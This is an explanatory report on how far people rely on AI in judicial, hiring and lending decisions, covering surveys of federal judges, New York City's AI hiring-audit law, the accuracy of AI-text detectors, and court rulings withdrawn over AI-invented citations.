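| Used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Used AI to make decisions | 1.8% |

The last two figures each represent two judges. The 61.6% figure is therefore weak evidence of who decides cases, since it includes a judge who once tried ChatGPT on a speech.

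Judges' answers depended on how the question was worded. Only 38.4% had never used any of the listed products, but 51% said they didn't use AI in their work. Fifteen judges reported using a listed product and then said they didn't use AI, including three who used one weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges forgot or used the tools too rarely to mention them. Some may also not think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI. Westlaw's AI was the most widely used product, at 38.4% of judges, compared with 28.6% for ChatGPT. If judges had been asked only whether they used AI, the survey would have put usage at 49%, and even the list of products can miss AI features built into other software.

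Linna said in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that the random sample is a good basis for extrapolating to all federal judges. The margin of error of about 9 percentage points accounts for chance in drawing the sample, but not for differences between judges who replied and those who didn't. Of the 112 who replied, 69 (62%) had used AI. If none of the other 390 had, the share of the whole sample would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither is likely, but if 40% of the 390 had used AI, the share would be 45%. Bankruptcy judges replied most often and appeals judges least often, but weighting the answers by type of judge only raises the 62% to about 63%.

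It's hard to tell whether the figure is too high or too low. Judges interested in AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, which would make the figure too high. Judges who are embarrassed about using AI may be less likely to answer, or may answer untruthfully, which would make it too low. They had reason to be embarrassed, because two federal judges had withdrawn rulings with AI-invented citations a few months earlier. One respondent said they would seriously consider resigning if they published such a ruling.

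Judges reported that someone else in their chambers used AI for legal research in 39.8% of cases, but some wrote that they didn't know what their clerks did. One in five judges formally prohibited AI in chambers, a third permitted it and a quarter had no official policy. These categories are only a rough guide to what judges allowed, since some who prohibited AI let clerks use Westlaw's AI for research, and some who encouraged it banned it for drafting.

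The figures for staff are probably too low, because a clerk who breaks a ban is unlikely to tell the judge, particularly where, as one respondent wrote, anyone caught would probably lose their job. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, an intern used ChatGPT for one of the two withdrawn rulings although the judge's policy prohibited it. Before he found out, that judge could have sincerely answered in a survey that nobody in his chambers used AI.

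No official count exists to check the survey against. Robert Conrad, director of the office that administers the federal courts, told a senator in 2025 that his office knew of some AI incidents but did "not systematically track" them nationally. He was referring to action judges had taken over suspect filings, though The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, read his statement as also covering rulings that judges had withdrawn. Estimates from AI-text detectors don't depend on judges' honesty, but they also have errors.

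### Court staff in other countries

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) cites two other surveys. In a 2023 survey by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, 40% of judges, lawyers and other people working in justice systems had used ChatGPT or similar tools for work, mostly to search for legal information and draft documents. In Colombia, the council that administers the courts found that about a third of 3,152 judicial employees had used AI systems, most commonly ChatGPT.

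The surveys covered different people and asked different questions, so the difference between these figures and the 61.6% in the United States doesn't show that use has grown. The UNESCO figure includes lawyers, who may use AI more than judges do, so it could overstate judges' use. But a question about tools like ChatGPT can miss AI inside legal databases. Colombian court employees were answering the body that runs their courts, so they had a reason to hide uses it might disapprove of.

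AI can affect a ruling even when court employees use it only for research. Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models without internet access on Colombian law, and only about half of the legal provisions the models cited in longer answers were correct. A judge who trusts a clerk's memo based on such an answer may apply the wrong law without using AI themselves.

### Recruiters who feel in control

Recruiters who truthfully report using AI may still misjudge its influence. Between September and December 2025, Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 US recruiters and other people involved in hiring (*Resume-ing Control*, 2026). They asked participants to reconstruct their most recent hire and describe what they had used AI for.

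Most of the recruiters felt that they alone controlled their decisions and that AI did only low-level work. One director of recruitment said his team didn't use AI for any "real decisions". But his team had Google's Gemini transcribe conversations with hiring managers about a job and turn them into interview questions and scoring criteria, which the team edited little. Other recruiters gave hiring managers AI summaries of interviews, and one of these recruiters said people very rarely checked the transcripts. Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes what recruiters look for and what they learn about applicants before they choose anyone.

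Some participants also let AI do the filtering. One recruiter used an AI agent that approved 15% of applicants, whom she moved to the next stage "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she gave the bot its instructions and was responsible for the result. She may well have been responsible, but the bot chose who got through, and she describes no check on the applicants it approved or turned down.

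The study is good evidence that recruiters can describe software as only an aid when it does much of the selection, but it can't show how common this is. The researchers chose only people who used generative AI in hiring. They recruited 19 of the 22 participants by contacting 560 people on LinkedIn, and the other three through acquaintances and referrals. They didn't observe any hiring or compare decisions made with and without AI, so they had to infer its influence from participants' descriptions. Some participants may have understood that influence well but wanted to sound responsible.

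Surveys probably understate AI's role when they ask recruiters whether it "makes decisions", but may overstate it when they ask companies whether they "use AI", because managers are under pressure to show that they do. One participant's company had made it a corporate goal for the following year to increase productivity by using AI.

### Employers, lenders and investors

No reliable source showed what share of employers used automated tools for hiring decisions when Wright and colleagues (2024) published *Null Compliance*, a study of New York City's disclosure law. Common figures tend to measure something broader. For example, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry report that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software. Some employers use this software only to store applications, so the figure overstates automated screening.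 Surveys could also understate it, because an employer's HR department may not know that a ranking feature is switched on.

Definitions affect lending surveys too. The FDIC's figure for automated small-business underwriting counts partial automation, so it overstates how many US banks make lending decisions without a person involved. The ECB's count of banks that use AI for credit scoring understates automation, because a bank whose traditional scorecard refuses thousands of people might truthfully report that it uses no AI.

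Screening was the most common use of AI in the survey of European venture capitalists. But a fund that reports using AI for screening might be using it to organise a list of companies or to reject thousands of them unread. To find out which, researchers would need to ask how many companies the software rejected and how many of those a person had looked at.

### New York City makes employers disclose

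New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, enforced since July 2023, requires some employers to disclose their screening tools. An employer or employment agency may not screen candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer or agency must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. These duties don't apply to the tool's vendor, even though it usually built the model.

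The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or how often it scores them above the median. The results are ratios like those in the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day an employer uses a tool in violation of the law counts separately.

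The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules limit this to three situations:

- The employer relies solely on the tool's output.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other single criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Suppose two employers buy the same software. The first gives its score a weight of 40%, and an interview and work experience 30% each, so the law applies. The second gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each, so the law doesn't apply, even though the score can still decide between two similar applicants. An outsider can't see the weights, and recruiters may not follow fixed weights at all.

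Under the rules, a tool used for early screening can be covered even if a person makes the final hiring decision. An employer whose software passes 50 of 1,000 applicants and rejects the rest would normally need an audit. But if the software only ranks all 1,000 and the recruiter reads just the top 50, the employer could argue that she gave more weight to the résumés than to the ranking. That may be true of the 50 she read, but she passed over the other 950 solely because of their ranking.

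### Few audits and many possible reasons

Wright and colleagues tested the law in autumn 2023 by having 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and didn't apply for any jobs. The search and a follow-up by email found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with job openings in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

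The other 253 didn't necessarily break the law. They may not have used a covered tool, or they may have decided that theirs didn't count. The share of employers that published a required audit could be anywhere from 5%, if all 267 used covered tools, to 100%, if only the 14 did. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

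The researchers also emailed employers to check whether they had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, so at least one missing audit reflects a change in behaviour. Employers that were breaking the law had little reason to reply, so the replies probably overstate compliance.

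The count of documents is probably somewhat low. Two of the audits became known only through the emails, and the students couldn't see notices that employers sent to people after they applied. Most employers in the sample also hire Cornell graduates, so the sample may not represent employers of warehouse or restaurant workers.

The published audits may also make screening tools look fairer than they are. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. But in related interviews, auditors said that many tools fall below that threshold and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. A bad result could help a rejected applicant sue, so an employer might rather risk a fine than publish it.

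Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Finding and archiving them took hundreds of hours because the city kept no public collection and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address.

Gerchick and colleagues also found that many audits lacked data on applicants' sex or race, which can hide a large gap. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the ratio of their pass rates is 0.84. It also rejects 30 people who didn't state their sex. If all 30 were women, the tool passed 42 of 130 women, and the ratio is 0.65. They found that such missing data could often put tools below the four-fifths threshold.

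### Enforcement

In December 2025, auditors for the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The number of violations a regulator finds is therefore weak evidence of how many exist.

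The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. The city received only two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. Even with better call handling, applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble finding violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. A demonstration could reveal a ranking feature that the employer hadn't mentioned, but not how far down the list its recruiters usually read.

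A separate law, Local Law 35, requires an annual report on the algorithms that city agencies use. In August 2026, the Comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools and relied on the agencies to report them, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its March report had listed a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are using more AI, or only that they are reporting more of what they already used.

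## Detecting machine-made decisions from texts, scores and records

Even when nobody reports using AI, a decision's wording, a series of scores, and the system's records can contain evidence that a machine played a part. Anyone can test a published ruling for machine-written text. Organisations usually keep scores and system records internal, but the records especially can show much more about who decided.

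### How a text detector works

An AI-text detector is software that estimates whether an AI model wrote a text. Most detectors learn from examples. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) built a detector for parliamentary documents, starting with 1,400 British and 1,400 Swedish texts from before ChatGPT's release. They had an LLM summarise each text and then had an LLM write a full text from the summary. Because the human and machine versions covered the same subjects, the detector had to learn differences in wording rather than topic.

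Their detector is simple enough for an accused author to see which features of the text counted against them. Pangram, a leading commercial detector, uses a neural network, which is much harder to inspect. It divides a text into segments, scores each one and combines the results, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). Pangram's developers also look for human texts that it wrongly flags and train it further on them.

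GPTZero, another commercial detector, relies partly on perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds the words. If the model gave the n words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each in light of the words before it, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Perplexity measures how improbable a text's words are under a language model. If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. LLMs favour likely words, so their texts tend to have low perplexity. Stock phrases that judges have repeated for decades also tend to have low perplexity, so a court should test a detector on rulings that predate LLMs before relying on it for new ones.

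### How often detectors are wrong

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly labels as machine-written. Its false negative rate is the share of machine-written texts that it misses. The detector gives each text a score, and the user or developer sets a threshold above which the text counts as machine-written. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more machine-written texts but wrongly labels more human-written ones.

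Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, and on matching passages from each of four LLMs. The passages came from novels, news, blogs, reviews and résumés. One detector, Pangram, made almost no mistakes on medium and long passages. All three commercial detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human passages as AI-written, according to Chicago Booth. The fourth, which is open-source, wrongly flagged up to 78%, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's research brief of the same title (2025).

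Jabarian and Imas recommend first deciding what share of human texts a detector may wrongly flag as machine-written, then setting the threshold to stay below that limit. With a limit of 0.5%, only Pangram still detected machine-written text well. But none of the passages were legal texts, and some of the samples were small. There were only 192 human résumés, and a detector that flagged none of them could still wrongly flag about 1.6% of human résumés in general.

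Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 human passages of about 500 words and two sets of 297 machine-written ones. For one set, the LLMs were given only a short request, such as to write a story about a lost dog. For the other, they were given five passages by a real author and instructed to imitate the style.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Machine passages missed, short request | Machine passages missed, imitated style |
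|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% |

Imitation matters for courts because a clerk can easily give an LLM five of a judge's earlier rulings and ask for a draft in the same style. The detectors missed 24% to 29% of imitated scientific writing but only 1% to 5% of imitated fiction. Epoch AI didn't test rulings, so the miss rate for them could be close to either.

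People can also try to evade detectors with a "humanizer", a program that rewrites machine-written text. In Jabarian and Imas's test, one humanizer barely affected Pangram. But in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of machine-written abstracts rewritten by a different humanizer. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a human wrote a text if the person submitting it had a reason to hide AI use.

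### Flags among a thousand rulings

Suppose an LLM drafted 50 of a court's 1,000 rulings. A detector that catches 90% of machine-drafted rulings would flag 45 of those 50. The share of its flags that are correct then depends on how many of the other 950 rulings it flags by mistake.

| False positive rate | Machine-drafted rulings flagged | Human-written rulings flagged | Share of flags that are right |
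|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 45 | 0.95 | 98% |
| 1% | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |

In general, if π is the share of rulings that are machine-drafted, t the share of these that the detector catches and f its false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

πt / [πt + (1 − π)f].

A detector's flags are less reliable when fewer texts are machine-drafted. In the survey of US federal judges, 1.8% said they used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases. If an LLM had drafted 1.8% of rulings and a detector had a 1% false positive rate, only 62% of its flags would be correct.

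The reliability of a flag depends heavily on the detector. Pangram's internal audits put its false positive rate at about one in 10,000, according to *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026), a post on a statistics blog. At that rate, almost every flag in the example would be right. Pangram's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) gives a rate of 9.24% for an early version of Originality.ai, which would make about two-thirds of the flags wrong. Pangram had an interest in making a competitor look bad, but Epoch AI also found more false positives for Originality.ai than for the other two detectors.

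Detectors are also less reliable when they label a text as partly machine-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays written before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled these essays "AI", but their false positive rates were much higher when "mixed" labels were counted too.

An AI detector that checks enough of a person's writing will probably flag some of it. If a judge has written 100 rulings without AI, and the detector has a 1% false positive rate with independent errors, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

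A second detector can help, but it may miss more machine-written text than the first. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled machine-written, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them human. High overall agreement can also mislead. Pew Research Center found that two versions of Pangram agreed on 96% of web pages, but they would have agreed on about 90% by chance because both labelled most pages human.

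### What a correct flag leaves open

Even when a detector correctly flags a text as AI-written, the ideas may be a person's. Karr and colleagues asked an LLM to improve the prose of research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero had flagged none of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%. The LLM had done more than correct the grammar, though the research was still the authors' own.

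*When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* makes a similar point about conference papers. If some authors use AI only for the wording and others use it for the substance, but both groups have it write similar amounts of text, a detector flags both equally often. Each group therefore makes up the same share of correct flags as it does of AI users.

Suppose the judge decided the outcome before asking for a draft in 40 of the 50 machine-drafted rulings, and took it from the draft in the other ten. The detector flags 36 of the 40 and nine of the ten. At a 1% false positive rate, it also flags 9.5 human-written rulings. The outcome therefore came from the LLM's draft in only nine of the 54.5 flagged rulings, or 17%.

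A person can also write the text of a decision that a machine made. A judge might ask a chatbot which side should win, accept the answer without studying the file, and write the reasons herself. If she did this in 30 of the 950 human-written rulings, the LLM would have chosen the outcome in 40 cases in total, and the detector would still find only about nine of them.

### Two disputed flags on court rulings

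Colombia's Supreme Court used an AI-text detector in rejecting an appeal, and the same detector then flagged the court's own ruling. The court can't easily treat the first flag as good evidence against the appellant while dismissing the second, though the second doesn't prove that the court used AI. The detector may have been right about both texts, or it may have reacted to formal legal Spanish or to standard passages that lawyers and judges copy from statutes and earlier rulings. The court could have checked for such false positives by running the detector on a few hundred of its rulings from before 2022. Even a correct flag would not have shown that the arguments in the appeal were bad.

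Another Colombian case, the Corte Suprema de Justicia's *AC739-2026* (2026), had much better evidence. A lawyer cited nonexistent rules and rulings, blamed a transcription error, and then submitted a corrected version that also contained invented rules. According to Fasecolda, Colombia's insurance federation, he later admitted using AI for both documents, and the court fined him 15 times the minimum wage. Anyone can look up a citation, and the lawyer was at fault for not checking his, whether or not he had used AI. In a third case, the Corte Suprema de Justicia's *AP1902-2026* (2026), the appeal included a statement that AI had helped to write it, so no detector was needed.

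A social media post in May 2026 claimed that a recent federal ruling from eastern Oklahoma was about half machine-written (Golub 2026, *A federal court opinion that was about half AI-composed*). The claim remains unconfirmed, but after similar claims about other rulings, the judges acknowledged that AI had been involved.

Neither the request nor the order in the Henryetta case establishes who drafted the opinion. In July 2025, the Muscogee (Creek) Nation (2025) asked the court to stop the city of Henryetta from prosecuting Native Americans for conduct on the Nation's reservation. *City of Henryetta ordered to stop prosecutions of Native Americans* (Moore, 2026) reported that the court granted the request on 13 May 2026. The order bars such prosecutions until the court decides otherwise, whether or not the accused belongs to the Nation.

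The flag may be a false positive, which is more likely for a text that a detector labels only partly machine-written. The judge or a clerk may have decided the case and used an LLM to polish the prose, or an LLM may have written whole sections. Judges also sometimes adopt passages from the winning side's brief, so some of the flagged text could have come from the lawyers. The Nation's 35-page motion is public, so anyone can compare it with the flagged passages. One would need the drafts to find out whether the judge had reached a decision before any LLM wrote about it.

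### Estimates for whole collections

Detectors are more useful for estimating how common machine-written text is than for accusing one person. Researchers can measure the false positive rate on documents from before ChatGPT and correct for it:

true share = (share flagged − f) / (t − f).

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran Pangram on 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a civil case, from US federal courts, with 200 drawn at random from each year from 2019 to 2026. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. It flagged 1.0% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026.

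If Pangram caught 90% of the complaints that contained machine-written text, the true share in early 2026 was about 20%. With only 200 complaints from that year, chance could have moved the measured 18% several points in either direction. The archive Shah and Levy used also contains too few complaints by people without lawyers. If these people use AI more than lawyers do, the real share is higher. Pangram gave the researchers access to its detector, but they can check its accuracy against complaints from before 2023 without relying on the company's claims.

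These are litigants' texts, so the 18% doesn't measure how often judges use AI. The study helps with one gap in Jabarian and Imas's test by showing that Pangram rarely flags human-written legal documents of this kind. Researchers could apply the same method to rulings, with each court's older rulings as the baseline.

In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, on 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese government-related sources. It flagged almost no text from 2021 in any of them, but by 2026 four of the ten had a statistically significant amount of flagged text. On average, Pangram flagged 7% of the text in the Chinese documents and 5% in the American ones. The share was 13% at the Chinese internet regulator and 10% at *Military Review*, a US Army journal. White House science policy releases and AI-related documents in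 the *Federal Register*, where US agencies publish their rules, showed no sign of AI writing.

Pangram partly funded this study, so it had an interest in results that made its detector look useful. The near-zero figures for 2021 are evidence against widespread false positives, but some of the 2026 samples were tiny, such as the five White House releases. Independent evidence of Pangram's accuracy in Chinese is also limited. Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that the results may reflect how officials produce documents more than how policymakers use AI, and advise against confident claims about single documents.

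Machine-written text also rose steadily in British and Swedish parliamentary documents from 2022 onwards, according to Suvanto and colleagues. The Next Web (2026) reports that Pew found signs of AI authorship on roughly 1% of .gov pages and about 10% of .com pages. That sample includes many pages from before ChatGPT, so the share among new government pages is probably higher.

### Detecting a machine from its scores

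Many decisions leave no text to analyse. A recruiter may record only a rating from 1 to 5 for each applicant, and a lender only a risk grade. *Who's Your Judge?* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced "judgment detection", the task of telling whether a person or an LLM gave a set of scores. The detector uses only the scores and the items that received them, such as grades and the essays they were given to.

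LLMs and people tend to reward different things. If a grader consistently prefers longer answers, for example, the grader is more likely to be an LLM. The researchers' program, J-Detector, looks for such patterns using three kinds of information:

- the scores themselves, including how scores for different qualities relate to each other;
- measurements of each item, such as its length, variety of words, readability, sentence structure and use of hedging phrases;
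- a small LLM's own ratings of the item, both for style, wording and format and for the qualities the original grader was judging.

A classifier trained on known human and LLM scores uses this information to give each judgment a number, which is positive if an LLM seems more likely to have made it and negative if a person seems more likely. J-Detector then adds up the numbers for all the judgments by the same grader. One judgment is usually weak evidence, but many together can be strong evidence. If each of 16 independent judgments favoured an LLM by odds of only 1.3 to 1, together they would favour it by 1.3¹⁶, or about 67 to 1.

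Li and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of machine judgments that the detector catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On a dataset in which people and LLMs compared pairs of chatbot answers, F1 for detecting the LLM judgments rose from 63.9% with one judgment to 85.0% with a group of sixteen. In the example with 1,000 rulings, cutting the text detector's false positive rate from 5% to 1% has a similar effect, raising its F1 from 63% to 86%.

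Two of the four datasets contain judgments of chatbot answers, one contains reviews of scientific papers, and one contains rankings of answers to everyday questions. None comes from hiring, credit or courts, and detection would often be harder in real screening. On the paper reviews, J-Detector's F1 fell from 97.2% to 72.3% when it had one score per paper instead of five. On the pairs of chatbot answers, it fell from 72.9% to 57.7% when the researchers merged the points on the rating scale into a few broad categories. A recruiter who clicks only "advance" or "reject" provides even less information. Mixing judgments from several LLMs also made detection much harder, and the judgments of larger and more capable models tended to look more human.

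An employer that wanted to check its recruiters could still try the method. It could have its LLM score old applications that recruiters had assessed before they had access to AI, then train a detector on the two sets of scores. LLMs' preference for LLM-written résumés might then be a useful clue. But a positive result would show only that a recruiter's scores resembled the LLM's. The recruiter might have copied the LLM's scores, or might have read every résumé and happened to like the same things.

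### What records can prove

Records made during a decision can show what happened before the final text or score existed. Karr and colleagues recommend examining drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation, and using a detector as one input at most. Four kinds of record are particularly useful for screening decisions.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
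|---|---|---|
| Response time | Nobody read the file, if the decision came too quickly | Whether a slower reviewer was actually reading |
| Override rate | The reviewer sometimes departed from the software | Whether she agreed after her own assessment or just copied |
| System log | What the software received and produced, and when | What the reviewer thought, or did with other software |
| Edit history | Whether the outcome or the draft came first, and what changed | What happened before someone pasted in a finished text |

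A fast rejection in the middle of the night, such as the one at 1:50 a.m. in a lawsuit over hiring software, is good evidence that no person reviewed the application. A slow rejection is only weak evidence of human review, because software can delay emails until the morning. The time spent on each file is more informative. The human-written résumés in Jabarian and Imas's test averaged about 790 words, which take more than three minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A recruiter logged as rejecting 60 applicants in five minutes didn't read their résumés, though she might have checked each for a required licence.

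Interpreting an override rate requires knowing what reviewers decide when they don't see the software's recommendation, as in the Wisconsin bail trial. Planting errors in the files also helps. If an employer plants ten obvious errors, and a recruiter who reads the files has a 50% chance of catching each one, she would miss all ten only about once in a thousand times. A recruiter who does miss all ten is almost certainly not reading the files.

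Records of many cases can also show an algorithm's influence when a single file can't. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, the release rate dropped sharply at the score's cut-off, so the recommendation must have changed some of those decisions, though nobody could say which.

System logs can give more direct evidence of how a decision was made. In May 2026, a US federal judge ruled that the government had unlawfully cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants (AI Law Wiki, *AI & Law News for May 8, 2026*, 2026), worth roughly $100 million (Bloomberg Law, *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million*, 2026). Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting project, had used keyword searches and ChatGPT to find grants related to diversity.

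The court record included a prompt and the reasons ChatGPT gave. According to the ruling, as quoted in RedState's *Judge Blasts Use of ChatGPT in Federal Grant Purge* (2026), ChatGPT had assessed the grants "without any additional context beyond the cursory spreadsheet descriptions themselves". The record shows how little information the assessments rested on, which no text detector could have established. It doesn't mean that ChatGPT alone chose which grants to cancel, since officials had decided what to search for and what to do with the results.

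When a text was written can matter more than who wrote it. In a Colombian criminal trial, the defence found a draft conviction in the court's digital file before closing arguments, with an assessment of the evidence and an 18-year sentence. El Cronista reported that the draft also had signs of AI use. Colombia's Supreme Court overturned a lower court's decision and upheld the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial. A draft conviction at that stage is a reason to suspect that the judge had already decided, whether a person or an LLM wrote it. The suspicion would be weaker if the file had also contained a draft acquittal.

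The records that would show whether a person decided often don't exist. For example, there are no records of the adjusted credit limits at Credit2B or the search keywords at Barcelona's employment agency. To be able to prove that a person decided, an organisation has to save that person's first assessment, with the time, before the software shows its recommendation.

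## Court rulings found to have been written with AI

Judges rarely tell the parties when an LLM has helped to write a ruling. Most known cases were discovered because someone noticed a mistake, such as an invented precedent, a party who didn't exist or a chatbot's own words in the middle of the text. Some higher courts objected to the mistakes in these rulings, while others objected to a machine doing the judge's work.

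### Two American judges explain themselves

On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss an investors' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. According to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*, a lawyer for the company wrote to him about a series of errors in the opinion, including wrongly attributed quotations, but didn't mention AI. Neals withdrew the opinion and issued a corrected one in late August, with the same result.

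Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, then asked what part AI had played. In a letter to the office that administers the federal courts, Neals (2025) wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, breaking a ban on AI that he had until then announced only verbally. He added that his chambers (a judge's office and staff) had then released an early draft by mistake, before the usual review. A footnote in the corrected opinion says the court inadvertently issued a "preliminary draft opinion". As Neals quotes it, the footnote doesn't mention AI, so someone who read only that opinion would have learned about the filing error but not the use of AI.

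The errors in Mississippi were worse. A group of teachers, students and parents had challenged House Bill 1193, a 2025 state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July 2025, the federal judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which briefly blocks a law until the court can consider the case more fully. Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that the order named eleven plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, among them the Mississippi Library Association. It also attributed four phrases to the law that don't appear there, including "critical race theory", and relied on declarations from four people who weren't in the record and may not exist.

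The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version, backdated to 20 July, and removed the original from the public docket (the list of documents in a case). He called the mistakes "clerical".

In October, Wingate (2025) told the courts' administrative office that a law clerk, a lawyer who assists a judge, had used the AI search tool Perplexity "to synthesize publicly available information on the docket". He said his chambers, too, had filed an early draft by mistake. By "clerical", he explained, he had meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in the core legal reasoning or the result. A docket lists the parties to a case, so anyone who compared the draft with it would have found the 11 extra plaintiffs within minutes.

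Neals and Wingate wrote a day apart, and both letters contain the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." They may have had the same advice, in which case the letters aren't independent accounts. Both judges said who had used the software, but neither said when he reached his decision or whether he read the draft before its release, so the letters don't show who decided each case.

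### The Fifth Circuit's decision

In August 2025, Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while a lawsuit continues, and incorporated the corrected order into it. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A year later, according to News From The States, the appeals court told the lawyers to prepare to argue whether a different judge should take over the case. *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* (Brewer, 2026) reports that one judge asked at the hearing whether the court could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision.

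It emerged at the hearing that even the corrected order cited a case that doesn't exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned this citation in July 2025, according to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026). Three months later, Wingate described new safeguards in his letter: a second clerk would review every draft, and staff would attach a printout of every case it cited. His staff would have found the problem if they had applied the printout rule to the corrected order, because they couldn't have printed a case that doesn't exist.

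Wingate's chambers revised the order specifically to remove false statements but missed one, and left it in after a news site pointed it out. This weakens the explanation that the errors got through only because a draft had skipped review.

On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the Fifth Circuit vacated (cancelled) the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to another judge. Judge Jerry Smith called the earlier proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" (quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever*, 2026). Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined his opinion. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the last paragraph, which contains the outcome, and so did not endorse the criticism.

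Smith objected to the invented material and also to the legal analysis, in which Wingate had taken the plaintiffs' claims as true "with barely a glance at the arguments of the defendants". Judges can make that second mistake without any software. Because Smith relied on both objections, the decision doesn't settle whether invented facts and citations would have been enough to overturn an otherwise legally sound injunction.

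The invented material mattered most in the decision to reassign the case. Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning at length. Under one of its tests, the court considers whether the judge would find it hard to set aside findings that proved wrong, whether a new judge would help preserve public respect for the courts, and whether that benefit outweighs the work that would have to be repeated. Smith noted that Wingate had cut the false facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. He thought a judge in that position would be tempted to prove that his first view was right.

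That is close to anchoring. A draft can keep influencing a judge after someone removes its errors, so the corrected CorMedix opinion is weak evidence that Neals had decided before he saw a draft, even though it reached the same result as the first.

The appeals judges relied on Wingate's own account of how the errors arose, and they made no finding about who had chosen the outcome. Smith wrote that the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" had manipulated the law, but this reads as sarcasm. The judges could compare the two versions of the restraining order only because the state had attached the original to a later motion, which Smith called lucky. Wingate had arranged for the clerk's office to keep a copy, but the public couldn't see it on the docket.

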